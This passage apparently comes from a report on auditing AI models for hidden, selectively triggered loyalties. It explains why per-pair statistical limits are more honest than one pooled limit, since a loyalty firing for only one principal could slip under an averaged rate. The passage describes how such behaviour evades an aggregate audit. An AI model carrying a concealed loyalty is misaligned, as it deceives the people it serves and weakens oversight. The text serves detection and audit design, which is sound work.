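Reporting a limit for each pair is more honest than reporting one limit for the whole audit. The auditors could have used all 4,000 conversations in the formula and reported a much lower limit of 0.075%, but that limit applies to the average rate across 200 pairs, and a selective loyalty would not fire for 199 of them. A loyalty that fired 13.9% of the time for one pair and never for the others would have an average rate of only 0.07%, which is below that limit.

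A reader who knows how often a condition comes up can turn this limit into a number of possible firings. If 100 out of a million conversations met one of the tested conditions for one of the tested principals, the loyalty could still fire in about 15 of those 100.

Auditors with several kinds of access need to state separately what each kind rules out, because a limit from conversations does not apply to a search of the training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, similarly has separate sections for evidence from use, monitoring the training process and monitoring the training data.
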